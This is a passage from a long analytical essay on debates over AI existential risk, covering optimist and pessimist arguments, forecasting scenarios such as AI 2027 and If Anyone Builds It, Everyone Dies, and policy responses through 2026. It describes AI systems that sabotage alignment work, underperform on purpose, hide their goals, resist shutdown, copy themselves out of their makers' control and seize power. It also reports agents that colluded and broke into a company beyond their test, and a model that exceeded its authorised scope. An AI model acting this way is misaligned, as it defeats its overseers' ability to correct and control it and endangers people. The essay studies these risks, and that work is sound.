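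Grace's comparison with drawing faces is a strong reply to the idea that small errors must be fatal. Even if ten components of value multiply together, a machine that gets each one 99 per cent right keeps 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, of the total. The comparison is weaker as evidence that the errors will be small. People can easily see that a face lacks a nose, but they have to infer values from behaviour, which also contains mistakes and hypocrisy. One commenter on her essay pointed out that it is much harder to test whether a machine has understood values than whether it can draw a face. Grace also allowed that an AI might only pretend to have the values its trainers want, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

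On the third premise, she argued that people are powerful mainly because they inherit knowledge and work together. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. By this argument, an AI somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann would not conquer the world alone. A million copies might, but she left open how much AI labour there would be and how much of it would go towards seizing power.

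Grace's broadest objection was that the argument for doom also seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual, yet people don't expect them to end the world. The obvious difference is that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike a corporation, might not need human workers and customers. Grace anticipated such answers and said that the argument should then be based explicitly on that difference. She concluded that it was reasonable to worry about AI, but that she could not see how anyone became overwhelmingly confident of disaster. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that earlier work had filled the gaps she identified or that a slightly different argument avoided them, and that existing alignment methods were probably not good enough.

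In early 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcast Bankless that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) answered him claim by claim in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, because he thought other optimists had tended not to. He argued that human values are less complicated than Yudkowsky supposes, and that talk of a vast space of possible minds is misleading because the minds people can build and train probably occupy a small and fairly uniform part of it.

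Pope also disputed the lesson pessimists draw from evolution. They often point out that people evolved to seek energy-rich food and now eat ice cream, as if a mind that had behaved well in training went wrong in a new environment. Pope argued that no ancestral human tasted ice cream, while a modern child tastes it, enjoys it and learns to want it. The ancestor and the child are two minds with different training, and neither changed its goals when its surroundings changed. Evolution shaped the brain's rewards and each person learns values from experience, whereas AI developers choose both the rewards and the experience.

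That weakens the analogy considerably, but it does not show that developers will choose well, or that a system's goals will hold once it can do things that nobody could include in its training.

Later in 2023 Pope and another researcher, Nora Belrose, made the positive case in an essay called "AI Is Easy to Control". They argued that an AI is easier to control than a person. Parents and employers can change only a person's surroundings and have to guess at the effects, but engineers can read and alter every number in a neural network. The standard training method adjusts all of those numbers at once. Engineers can also run the same system through thousands of invented situations without it remembering any of them.

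Belrose and Pope expected a network to learn good values before it could scheme. They argued that small children learn basic morality before they can outwit adults, and that almost everything people write is full of moral judgements. Each generation of controllable AI could then help people control the next. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent.

Engineers can see every number in a network, but they mostly don't know what the numbers mean. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called them "giant inscrutable matrices" and warned that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Belrose and Pope are right that engineers have far more control than evolution did, but whether that control is enough depends on whether engineers can recognise the faults they need to remove.

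Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the same complaint about evidence in the pessimists' later work. They wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on vague theory illustrated with long parables and analogies where a reader would expect proof.

### Understanding a value and having it

Matthew Barnett had argued more specifically in October 2023 that one part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected, and that MIRI's members should therefore have become more hopeful. He didn't claim that alignment was solved. He recalled that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI used to describe the difficulty of writing a function that sorts good outcomes from bad ones roughly as a person would. By 2023 developers had something close to that. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered about as sensibly as an ordinary person when given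 a description of a situation and asked whether it was good.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them. A con artist, for example, needs an excellent understanding of what his victims care about, but uses it to exploit them. Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction in 2008, between a machine's model of the world and the scores it gives to outcomes.

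Barnett's point holds against part of that reply, because developers can read the model's judgements and use them as the scores. If they train a second AI to produce plans that GPT-4 approves of, the danger comes from GPT-4's mistakes. If GPT-4 wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000, an AI that considers ten bad plans will almost never find a mistake, but one that considers a million will find about a hundred. If those plans also score higher than any honest one, the AI will choose one of them. This is the same as the burning-building problem, except that the goal is described far better and the AI optimizes for it far harder.

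So Barnett has the stronger argument about weak and moderate optimisation, where a judge with ordinary human sense is enough. The question remains unsettled for systems that search much harder than their judges can follow. The old warnings were mainly about those systems, but they were often presented as if nobody would be able to build an AI with even GPT-4's ordinary good sense.

### How one premise produces very different figures

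Pessimists and optimists by now agreed that language models understand a great deal about human values, that today's models mostly behave well, and that nobody can verify what goals a model has, but they gave very different probabilities of catastrophe. In June 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that, with existing techniques, a powerful AI would kill everyone with a probability of roughly 1. In 2023 Pope put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, and his essay with Belrose put the chance of takeover at 1 per cent.

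Christiano's estimates varied with the question, and more than one could be quoted as his P(doom). In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated that misaligned AI would reduce the future's expected value by about 10 per cent, and said that many people who cared about AI risk would give a higher figure. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

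Most of the gap between a 1 per cent estimate of catastrophe and near-certainty can come from disagreement over one question, whether good behaviour survives an increase in ability. In a simple illustration, ten equal steps separate today's models from a superintelligence, and a failure at any one of them is fatal.

| Chance that good behaviour survives each step | Chance of a failure somewhere in ten steps |
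|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% |
| 99.5% | 5% |
| 97.5% | 22% |
| 70% | 97% |

The steps are invented, and none of these writers calculated his figure this way, but the table shows why evidence from existing models has changed so few minds. If a new model is more capable than the last and still behaves well, the result barely favours a forecast of 99.9 per cent over one of 97.5 per cent. Five such results in a row should favour the 99.9 per cent forecast by nearly six to one over a forecast of 70 per cent for each. Yudkowsky would answer that he never thought the risk was spread evenly. He expects failures to arrive together near the end, when an AI first has a real chance of winning, so he also predicts good behaviour until then.

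The assumption that one failure is fatal matters as much as the percentages. Christiano and the optimists expect people to survive most early failures and repair the fault before taking the next step. By 2026, some failures had occurred that people could examine.

### What the systems of 2026 did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

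This supports the pessimists on a point that Barnett's argument leaves open. Models of this kind could almost certainly have explained why breaking into a company is wrong, but that knowledge did not stop them. The agents also gained access and information that nobody had given them to do better at something else, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Yudkowsky had also warned that people could not rely on keeping AI systems separate or setting them against one another. However, he was thinking of superintelligences that could prove things about each other's code, while these agents cooperated by sending messages.

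The incident resembles Christiano's story more closely. The agents pursued a score, the easiest kind of goal to measure, and did serious damage to someone outside the test without any apparent wish to rule the world. People also survived the failure and could study it. METR was able to examine the agents' reasoning, so the agents had not hidden it well, and the developers got another try. But a test that asked for cyberattacks doesn't show much about ordinary use. It also doesn't show what agents would do if they could defeat humanity, which is the case Yudkowsky cares about.

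In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Optimists can rightly point out that the tests found a fault before release, and that OpenAI acted on the result despite having a great deal of money at stake. Pessimists can also rightly point out that, after years of work on alignment and a serious incident two months earlier, OpenAI had still built a more advanced model that went beyond its instructions. But such tests catch only models that misbehave during testing. If a developer keeps revising a model until it passes, the final model may behave well or may have learned to recognise tests, and the pass itself doesn't show which.

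The best recent evidence for optimism is a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which automated AI researchers worked on ten known alignment failures and mitigated all ten. Christiano had predicted in 2022 that AI would be able to help with alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous. Belrose and Pope's hope that each generation of AI will help control the next also depends on AI being able to give such help. Yudkowsky had been much more doubtful that people could get help of this kind that was both safe and useful.

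Ten out of ten is a small sample, however. Automated researchers that could mitigate only 74 per cent of such failures would still manage ten in a row about one time in twenty. Mitigating a failure also may not mean removing it entirely. And people had identified these ten failures beforehand and could measure progress on them, whereas the pessimists' case rests on a failure that stays invisible until the AI is strong enough for it to matter. A stronger test would be to hide a fault deliberately and see whether automated researchers can find it.

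## Written scenarios of good and bad outcomes

Arguments about alignment rarely cover the years between today's models and superintelligence, including who would notice an AI's bad goals, what rival companies would be doing at the time, and how an AI in a data centre would come to control anything outside it. Since 2021 several writers have described those years in stories that give dates for the events.

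Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, posted "What 2026 Looks Like" on LessWrong in August 2021. He got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT he predicted that models would reason by writing out intermediate steps, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published a longer scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025). They thought most claims about the future were too vague to check, and wanted to make predictions that people could grade afterwards.

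The other authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an outstanding record in competitions; Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI hardware; and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material to make it readable. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the companies and governments involved, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

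Detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true. Lifland acknowledged this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that the group had aimed for as much plausibility as the level of detail allowed. Readers, however, tend to judge detailed scenarios more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked a second group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break, and the second group gave a higher probability. The two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone, because the break happens whenever both do. Yudkowsky used this experiment in the Sequences to warn readers about vivid predictions.

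A good story can show that a path to disaster or success has no obvious gaps, which matters when critics say that no such path exists. Any estimate of how likely that path is depends on the forecasts and theories behind the story.

### *AI 2027*, step by step

"AI 2027" follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI systems to speed up research on the next. The scenario measures the speed-up as the number of weeks OpenBrain would need, without help from AI, to make the progress in algorithms that it makes in one week with it.

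| Date in the story | System | Speed-up | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Writes code well under close management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly equals the best human research engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Does any coding task better, faster and more cheaply than people |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Each copy is better at AI research than any person |

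In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because the company still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. AI 2027 includes the bottleneck that Hanson's side of the takeoff debate emphasised, but still forecasts superintelligence by December.

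In *AI 2027*, rivalry with China takes away the time people might have used to be careful. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. By autumn, DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is two months behind OpenBrain, and anyone at OpenBrain who wants to stop has to explain why China should be allowed to take the lead.

Agent-4 acquires the wrong goals, for reasons close to those in *AGI Ruin*. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow area the trainers can't tell an honest claim from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to do research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and treats its makers' rules as an annoyance. It also thinks in long lists of numbers that people can't read. *AI 2027* says that if AIs of this kind still reason in readable English,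 people will notice bad goals much more easily, and the whole story should be more hopeful.

OpenBrain's safety team finds indirect, inconclusive evidence against Agent-4. Adding random noise to its network improves its work on some alignment tasks, which suggests it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Tools that read its internal activity also show it thinking about deception when it has no reason to. A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times, and in October a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

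### The two endings

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is advising the government and running much of the economy. People are happy with the results, and they mock AI safety researchers because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own country's armed forces to hand over more control. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which both countries adopt a new system, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are taking up space it wants for factories and solar panels.

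In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share thoughts and questions them separately, and they contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which thinks in English. This slows research a great deal, since Agent-4 could by then make it 70 times as fast and Safer-1 can make it only 20 times as fast. To keep its lead, the government forces OpenBrain's American rivals to sell their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises the company's share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 per cent. Researchers have an aligned system by January 2028 and an aligned superintelligence by April.

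MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic one, because the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The largest is probably that alignment research, after limited progress in twenty years, solves its main problem in about three months. AIs do most of the work, but the first of them is misaligned. *AI 2027* concedes that by April people cannot independently check whether the alignment method worked, because AIs wrote most of the tests.

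The better ending is also not very good. Ten to twenty executives and officials control the superintelligence, and the 2028 election stays fair because enough of them choose to keep it fair. By 2030, the AIs have helped overthrow the Chinese government, and most countries are joining a world government under American control. Disease and poverty are largely gone. *AI 2027* presents this ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in charge from the same starting point, and says plainly that it does not recommend it.

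### The forecast behind the story

The date of 2027 came from a separate model. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The model projects this "time horizon" forward to the point where an AI could do all of a leading company's coding. It gives considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

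In June 2025 the physicist and blogger titotal published "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models", which showed the effect of that assumption. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within four years wherever it starts. Going from a 15-minute horizon to a month of work, about 10,000 minutes, takes 28 months. Starting from 15 seconds, a horizon one-sixtieth as long, takes only 36. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the two would take 42 and 69 months. The forecast therefore depended much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what AI could do in 2025, and titotal found little evidence for that shape.

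The forecasters accepted some of the criticism, and their July 2025 changes pushed the model's median date back by a year and a half. They also had to replace a published graph whose curve the model had not produced. They had never fully agreed with each other. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, had expected fully automated coding to take about three times as long as its partners did. Lifland's own median was 2030, although his model's output was December 2028. Many readers missed that the forecasters had called 2027 the single most likely year but had given somewhat later medians.

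### How the story has fared

Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* assessed the group's own forecasts and estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent.

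Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gives an overall figure of 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category. In July 2026 they revised their estimate to "more like 75%", and in August AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, AI would take over coding in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028.

Some of the wrong predictions matter to the plot. "AI 2027" put other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but the leading American companies were within about two months of one another. A committee that stopped only one company would therefore achieve much less than it does in the slowdown ending. The story also has China's government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors found no sign of this.

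Most of the graded predictions concern how fast AI improves. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out on LessWrong that nobody can yet grade the claims about alignment in the same way. A good score for the 2025 revenue prediction is some reason to trust the one for 2027, but very little reason to believe that Agent-4 would betray its makers.

The authors' expected dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. They now forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the team reported slightly earlier dates again. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by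 January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All these forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The August update also added a method that is easier to check by hand. It assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, where *u* is how many times as fast AI makes engineers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that *u* is 2 today, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to *u* = 20. On these estimates, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That would take 21 months, until the spring of 2028.

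But the starting value is very uncertain. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest believable figure, which would delay the date until 2030. The team got similar dates from this method, the old one and a third based on revenue, but admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed what they already thought.

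The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself, and that nothing particularly scary will have happened beyond the hype of 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 already makes the second prediction hard to defend. The first is more important, but sceptics and their opponents would have to agree on what "meaningfully" means before they could judge it.

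### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book presents the case from *AGI Ruin* to a general audience, including the comparison of training with human evolution. It gives the human taste for calorie-free sweeteners as an example of a goal that drifted. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe, because engineers can't reach a probe to repair a fault that appears only after launch.

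The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about an AI called Sable. Its makers set it to work overnight on famous mathematical problems, using a new technique and an enormous number of chips. Sable works out that its makers would change its goals if they understood them, so it escapes by copying itself to outside computers. It earns money and manipulates people who don't know what they are working for. It later releases a virus that causes cancer, and people give it more and more computing power because they need it to find treatments. Eventually it no longer needs them, and everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one path among many and claim to know only the ending.

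They want an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI everywhere. It would require monitoring of collections of advanced chips above a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and would ban research into more efficient training. Governments would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even in a country that had not signed.

Reviewers outside the movement disagreed sharply. The Guardian's reviewer found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept, while New Scientist's called its arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Rationalists and their allies mostly shared the book's worry but criticised its argument. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander was broadly sympathetic but thought the Sable story read too much like science fiction. In Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the argument depends on a sudden jump in ability,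 which the book hardly defends. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote that he had hoped the book would update the case in light of modern AI and earlier criticism, but that it had not. He also thought it moved too quickly from imperfect alignment to a system that wants to take over.

Collier's objection is the most damaging to the claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If AI improves in small steps, as Christiano expects, extinction becomes only one possible result. *AI 2027* partly answers this objection, because its race ending reaches extinction through a series of systems that people could observe. But that ending requires two conditions that Yudkowsky and Soares had hoped to do without, that the systems hide their goals well and that rivalry stops people from acting on the evidence they have.

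### Losing influence without a revolt

"Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, describes a disaster in which no AI plots against anyone. Several of the six have long taken part in the movement's discussions, and others are university machine learning researchers. The paper begins by arguing that governments and companies serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so a ruler who ruins the population becomes poorer and weaker.

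AI could remove that need. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to listen to its citizens, because it doesn't depend on their taxes. The paper extends this argument to AI that supplies labour, military force and even culture. Each loss of influence makes the next more likely. For example, companies that employ hardly anyone could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-written media could persuade voters that those laws are fair. People might end up unable to secure even food or housing, without any single decision having caused it.

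This scenario extends the part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* in which institutions pursue measurable goals until nobody can correct them. It also resembles "Meditations on Moloch", because anyone who keeps people in charge is at a disadvantage against competitors who don't.

A critic can reply that aligned AIs would warn their owners and help them keep control. That would probably work for people who own a great deal. It would help others less, since someone with no income or bargaining power may be unable to act on even excellent advice. Voters could prevent this by securing a share of the wealth while they still have influence, but they would have to act while life was getting better for most of them.

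In the better ending of *AI 2027*, after 2029 nearly all government revenue comes from AI companies, most people live on a basic income, and the small circle that controls the AIs ranks above everyone else.

### Stories in which things go well

The best-known hopeful scenario is "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He has been close to the movement for years but wrote as an executive, for a wide public. He imagines AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and *AI 2027* borrows the phrase to describe what OpenBrain has in the scenario's June 2027.

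Amodei estimates that such a country would make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten, even allowing for the time cells take to grow and patients take to respond to treatment. That progress might prevent most infectious disease, cure most cancers and double the human lifespan. He also hopes poor countries could grow by 20 per cent a year, which would double their economies in under four years. He is less sure about politics. Intelligence doesn't favour democracy by itself, so he wants a coalition of democracies to get powerful AI first, deny rivals the best chips, and offer to share the benefits with countries that join.

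Amodei chose to write about what happens if people avoid the dangers, and he says little about how they would avoid them. Because he is cautious about how fast change will come, his medical predictions are more believable than those of writers who expect everything at once. However, his political plan is to race China, and in both endings of *AI 2027* people trust AIs they cannot check because they fear losing that race.

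In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology is complete and government is good. The book takes the form of a week of fictional lectures, interrupted by students and fables. Losing paid work is the easier problem, because people could still raise children, exercise and learn. But if a machine is a better parent, a pill gives the benefits of exercise and an implant supplies the knowledge, those activities lose their purpose too, which Bostrom calls deep redundancy.

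He answers that life could be full of pleasure and rich experience, and that people could do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that forbid short cuts, as players of a game do, and keep traditions or promises that only they can keep. He takes up the question of Yudkowsky's Fun Theory but is more willing to make pleasure a large part of the answer. Since he assumes the solved world from the start, the book can show only that reaching it might be worthwhile.

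*AI 2040* (July 2026), subtitled "Plan A", is the most detailed plan for getting to a good outcome. It was published by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Several companies in several countries continue to develop AI slowly under rules that each government can verify. Alexander, who contributed less than he did to *AI 2027* and is not a listed author, calls this joint system of regulation the linchpin of the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

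Life would still change quickly. According to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work. The problem Kulveit and colleagues describe would therefore arise during the slowdown, and the plan is meant to address it by spreading the technology's power widely and keeping decisions reversible.

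One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that delay would hold back inventions people need to address other problems, such as falling birth rates. Another wanted more discussion of a world in which AI's self-improvement stalls on its own, since the two governments would then have built a large system of control against a danger that had receded.

### What each story has to assume

| | Alignment | Speed | Who ends up with power |
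|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Fails, and the AIs hide it | Nine months from automated coding to superintelligence | Misaligned AIs |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Succeeds in about three months | About thirteen months | Ten to twenty Americans |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Fails with any known method | A sudden leap, in the story | One AI |
| "Gradual Disempowerment" | May succeed for each system | Gradual, with no single turning point | Institutions that no longer need people |
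| "Machines of Loving Grace" | Succeeds well enough | A century of biology in about a decade | A coalition of democracies |
| *Deep Utopia* | Already solved | Already over | Good government, by assumption |
| *AI 2040* | Succeeds over about a decade | Superintelligence in 2040 | Many countries and companies, under verified rules |

The hopeful scenarios all depend on alignment succeeding, and only *AI 2040* gives researchers much time to achieve it. To do so, it assumes that two rivals will agree to a deal and keep to it for years. *AI 2027* had considered such a deal for December 2027 and judged that the two governments would do nothing, even though the technical means of checking each other seemed likely to work. So *AI 2040* is plausible mainly if negotiations start much earlier, before either side thinks it is about to win.

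A good result in one column does not guarantee good results in the others. For example, a perfectly aligned AI could serve a dictator, and a slow, peaceful transition could still leave most people without influence.

### The view that neither kind of story is likely

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists outside the movement and often critical of it, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades.

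Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Factories had access to electric motors for decades before the motors raised output much, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence. A model that passes a medical exam can't treat patients until hospitals, insurers and courts have changed too.

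They also reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will far surpass people. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change the world, which people have always used tools to increase. They expect people's work to involve more and more supervision of AI, and they would rely on ordinary safeguards such as audits, limited permissions and systems that shut down safely. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted companies because that would create a single point of failure. They would rather protect hospitals, computer networks and other likely targets against misuse of AI by anyone.

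The slow adoption of past technologies is well documented, and it is a strong reason to doubt that a clever model would transform the economy within months. It is a weaker objection to *AI 2027*, because the decisive changes in that scenario happen inside one company, which needs nobody's permission to use its own AI. The software industry has also adopted AI unusually fast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. But programmers can test code easily and don't need a regulator's approval, so this example doesn't show that hospitals or courts will adopt AI as quickly.

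In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors wrote in Asterisk that they agreed on two points. AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a very strong form of AGI, and if companies built and deployed one within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. They still disagree about whether automating AI research would produce such a system quickly, or whether each advance would have to wait for experience that AIs can get only by working in the outside world.

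## From the forum to newspapers and lawmakers, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how the letter angered many people who worked on AI policy and exposed a conflict between those most worried about the harm AI already does and those most worried about future systems.

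Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down" in Time. He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would close the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a system.

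The ban would also apply to countries that had not agreed to it. If one of them built a cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, other countries should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an airstrike has a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The expected loss is 1 per cent of humanity, so the strike is worth it if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than 1 percentage point. Even some optimists put the total risk from AI above 1 per cent. But destroying one data centre removes only part of that risk, and if the owners rebuild it underground, the strike may only delay the danger. The case for force therefore depends as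 much on whether a ban would hold as on how dangerous AI is.

In the LessWrong discussion *Intelligence has no upper limit, instead of diminishing sharply in relative utility*, one commenter objected that it is irrational to take costly actions, such as long delays or nuclear war, without direct evidence. Yudkowsky argues that direct evidence would come too late to use. Others read his Time article as incitement. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, the short seller Steven Balik said in a debate published by Shapira, *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff". In the article, Yudkowsky asked states to enforce a treaty, as they do with nuclear weapons, and did not call on individuals to commit violence.

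The day after the article appeared, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about its prediction. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as well as Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The statement proposed no policy, so both people who wanted to ban advanced AI and people who were building it could sign. After that, journalists could no longer present the fear of extinction as one that only outsiders held.

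### MIRI turns to the public

In late 2020 MIRI said that its main research programme had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive announced that it would now put policy first, public communication second and research third. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments halted progress towards smarter-than-human AI, so it set out to persuade them to do so.

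Yudkowsky's plan from 2000 had called for rich believers, no interference from politicians, and ways to evade any regulation that passed. His institute now wanted politicians to intervene. Its main attempt to reach people who would never read LessWrong was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, read the book. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who follows AI news on thezvi, it convinced Casar that AI might kill everyone, before the events of summer 2026 made the subject urgent for his colleagues.

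### July to September 2026

On 21 July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives and cited the break-in as his reason. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development. According to the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter.

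On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who had moved to Anthropic from MIRI, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. On the BBC's *Newsnight* the next day, Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". Coxon's posts had 175 million views by the Stanford Review's count, and 27 members of Congress had reposted them.

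Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* asks why Coxon, a junior researcher, had this effect when his claims were not new. Bostrom had made them in 2014, and Hinton, who is far better known, had left Google in 2023 to make them freely. Coxon probably had this effect partly because he spoke seven weeks after an incident that people could picture. He also gave up a job at one of the companies he accused, which made his fear harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

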